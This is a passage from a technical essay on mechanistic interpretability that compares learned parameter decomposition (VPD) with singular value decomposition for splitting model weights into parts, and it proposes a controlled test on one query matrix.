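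However, contributions that don't cancel at the matrix's output can still cancel in later layers. Suppose that two unselected parts contribute $(3,0)$ and $(0,-3)$, and the next layer depends only on the sum of the two coordinates. That sum is 0 when both parts are on or both are off, but 3 or −3 when only one is on. Turning one part back on reduces the squared error at the matrix's output from 18 to 9, but raises the error in the next layer from 0 to 3. SVD is therefore guaranteed against damaging masks at each matrix's output, but not at the model's predictions, where VPD's robustness is measured.

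SVD is more stable than VPD. It returns the same parts every time unless some singular values are equal or nearly equal, while VPD's whole subcomponents had an average best match of only 0.28 between seeds. But repeatability is weak evidence of faithfulness when a method has no randomness. For example, SVD of the matrix that combined mechanisms A and B would mix them in the same way on every run.

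### A fair test on one query matrix

The query matrix of layer 1 would be a good place to compare VPD and SVD directly. VPD found 15 alive subcomponents in it, well below the rank limit of 768 parts that SVD can return. SVD would therefore have enough parts, and the test could focus on which method finds better directions. The parts are also the same size, since a singular part and a subcomponent of this matrix each consist of two vectors of 768 numbers. In comparisons between VPD and transcoders, the parts were not the same size.

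The difference between 15 and 768 doesn't by itself favour VPD. Fifteen rank-one parts have a combined rank of at most 15, so they can't sum to a matrix of higher rank. VPD started with 512 subcomponents for this matrix, and the rest of the weights are in the remainder and in the 497 subcomponents that it almost never marks as important. The claim for VPD is that the predictions hardly depend on these weights. A researcher could make the same claim about all but 15 of the singular parts, and both claims need testing.

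The test should leave the other 23 matrices intact and compare at least four sets of parts: VPD's subcomponents, plain singular parts, activation-weighted singular parts, and random perpendicular directions as a control.

- The same selector for every set. One version could use the simple rule of keeping the largest contributions. Another could train an importance network of the same size on the same text for each set, with the read and write vectors frozen. Otherwise, an advantage for VPD might come from its selector instead of its directions.
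- The same L0. Ideally, the researcher would measure the loss at several values, because one method could do better with two parts per token and the other with ten. The simple rule makes this easy. VPD's importances allow some variation through different cut-offs, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that they did not really train them for this purpose.
- The same masks. Each set needs a KL divergence under importance masks, random masks and a fresh adversarial search, with the same number of steps and the same sharing of sources across sequences.
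- The same freedom for the adversary. VPD has 513 masks per token here, counting the remainder's, while separate singular parts have 768. Combining the singular parts that are never selected into one remainder would reduce that number, but it would also relax the test, so the researcher should combine VPD's unused subcomponents in the same way.
- Text that none of the methods used for fitting or selection.

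Weight error should not decide the result, because by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem the top 15 singular parts have no more weight error than VPD's 15 subcomponents, whichever set the network uses. Measuring the divergence after removing the whole matrix would also help. If this changed the predictions very little, every set would pass and the test could not distinguish between them. That seems unlikely, because removing q:316 alone greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

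Bushnaq and colleagues have released the subcomponents, so this test needs new VPD runs only to check other seeds. If singular parts did as well as VPD under all the masks, the learned directions would add little on this matrix. If the singular parts did much worse with the same selector, this would be the first good evidence that the learned directions themselves justify some of the compute VPD uses. A second test should use an MLP matrix, where superposition may require more parts than SVD can return.

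### Combining the two approaches

The version of this test with a trained selector is a hybrid, because the selector learns when to use each part but the parts come from linear algebra. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues cite earlier methods as a partial precedent. Those methods learned masks for a network's existing parameters but usually did not predict new masks for each input.

By the same method of estimation, this hybrid would take about 4.4 billion operations per token, around 60% of VPD's total. The masked network is smaller with the 18,432 singular parts of all 24 matrices and needs no remainder, but the hybrid still needs the importance network, the random masks and the adversarial search. A large saving in computation would require a much smaller importance network or far fewer training steps.

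VPD could also start from the singular parts and then train them. It currently begins with 400 steps that fit random read and write vectors to the weights, whereas SVD could supply an exact fit immediately. Skipping those steps would shorten the run by only 0.1%, so the main potential benefit is a better or more stable result. Starting all seeds from the same parts would probably make them agree more, but this might only reflect the shared starting point. SVD also can't fill all of the 3,072 or more component slots VPD reserves for each MLP matrix, so the rest would need another starting value.

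Yan and colleagues have already tested a hybrid, a fine-tuned version of GPT-2. The fine-tuning used about 1/800 as much text as VPD used on its smaller model, but it did not optimize for robustness or for using few parts per input.

Mayner combined the approaches in the opposite order, using gradient statistics to group subcomponents that VPD had learned. On the 67-million-parameter model, grouping by K-FAC performed worse than both co-activation and a control that ignored the direction of each subcomponent's effect on the output. Adding a statistic that takes little compute therefore won't necessarily improve a learned decomposition.

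### When the cheaper method is enough

SVD is enough for questions about the weights themselves, such as where fine-tuning changed a model and whether a few directions account for most of the change. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using VPD on these weight changes in future, but SVD can already find their largest directions in minutes. SVD can't show whether the model uses those directions, so researchers should still remove them and measure the effect.

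Activation-weighted SVD is a sensible choice for compression, where average performance is the goal. For bulk edits such as removing memorised text, plain SVD and K-FAC did about equally well on OLMo-2 7B, which suggests trying plain SVD first. With these edits, the researcher can check the edited model directly and doesn't need each deleted part to be a mechanism.

A factorisation that takes little compute can also provide candidate components for a known behaviour. If removing one singular component from the full model eliminates a prediction and leaves predictions on other text unchanged, this is good causal evidence for the effect of that edit, however the researcher found the component. Training a full decomposition first would be a poor use of compute if the project needs only that edit.

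The training-free method alone can't show that a short list of parts explains a prediction and the rest don't matter. Showing this requires masking parts randomly and adversarially and measuring the effect on the final output, even if the parts come from SVD. For one prompt, these tests take a few hundred passes through the model, but training an importance network that covers all text takes most of the compute that VPD needs.
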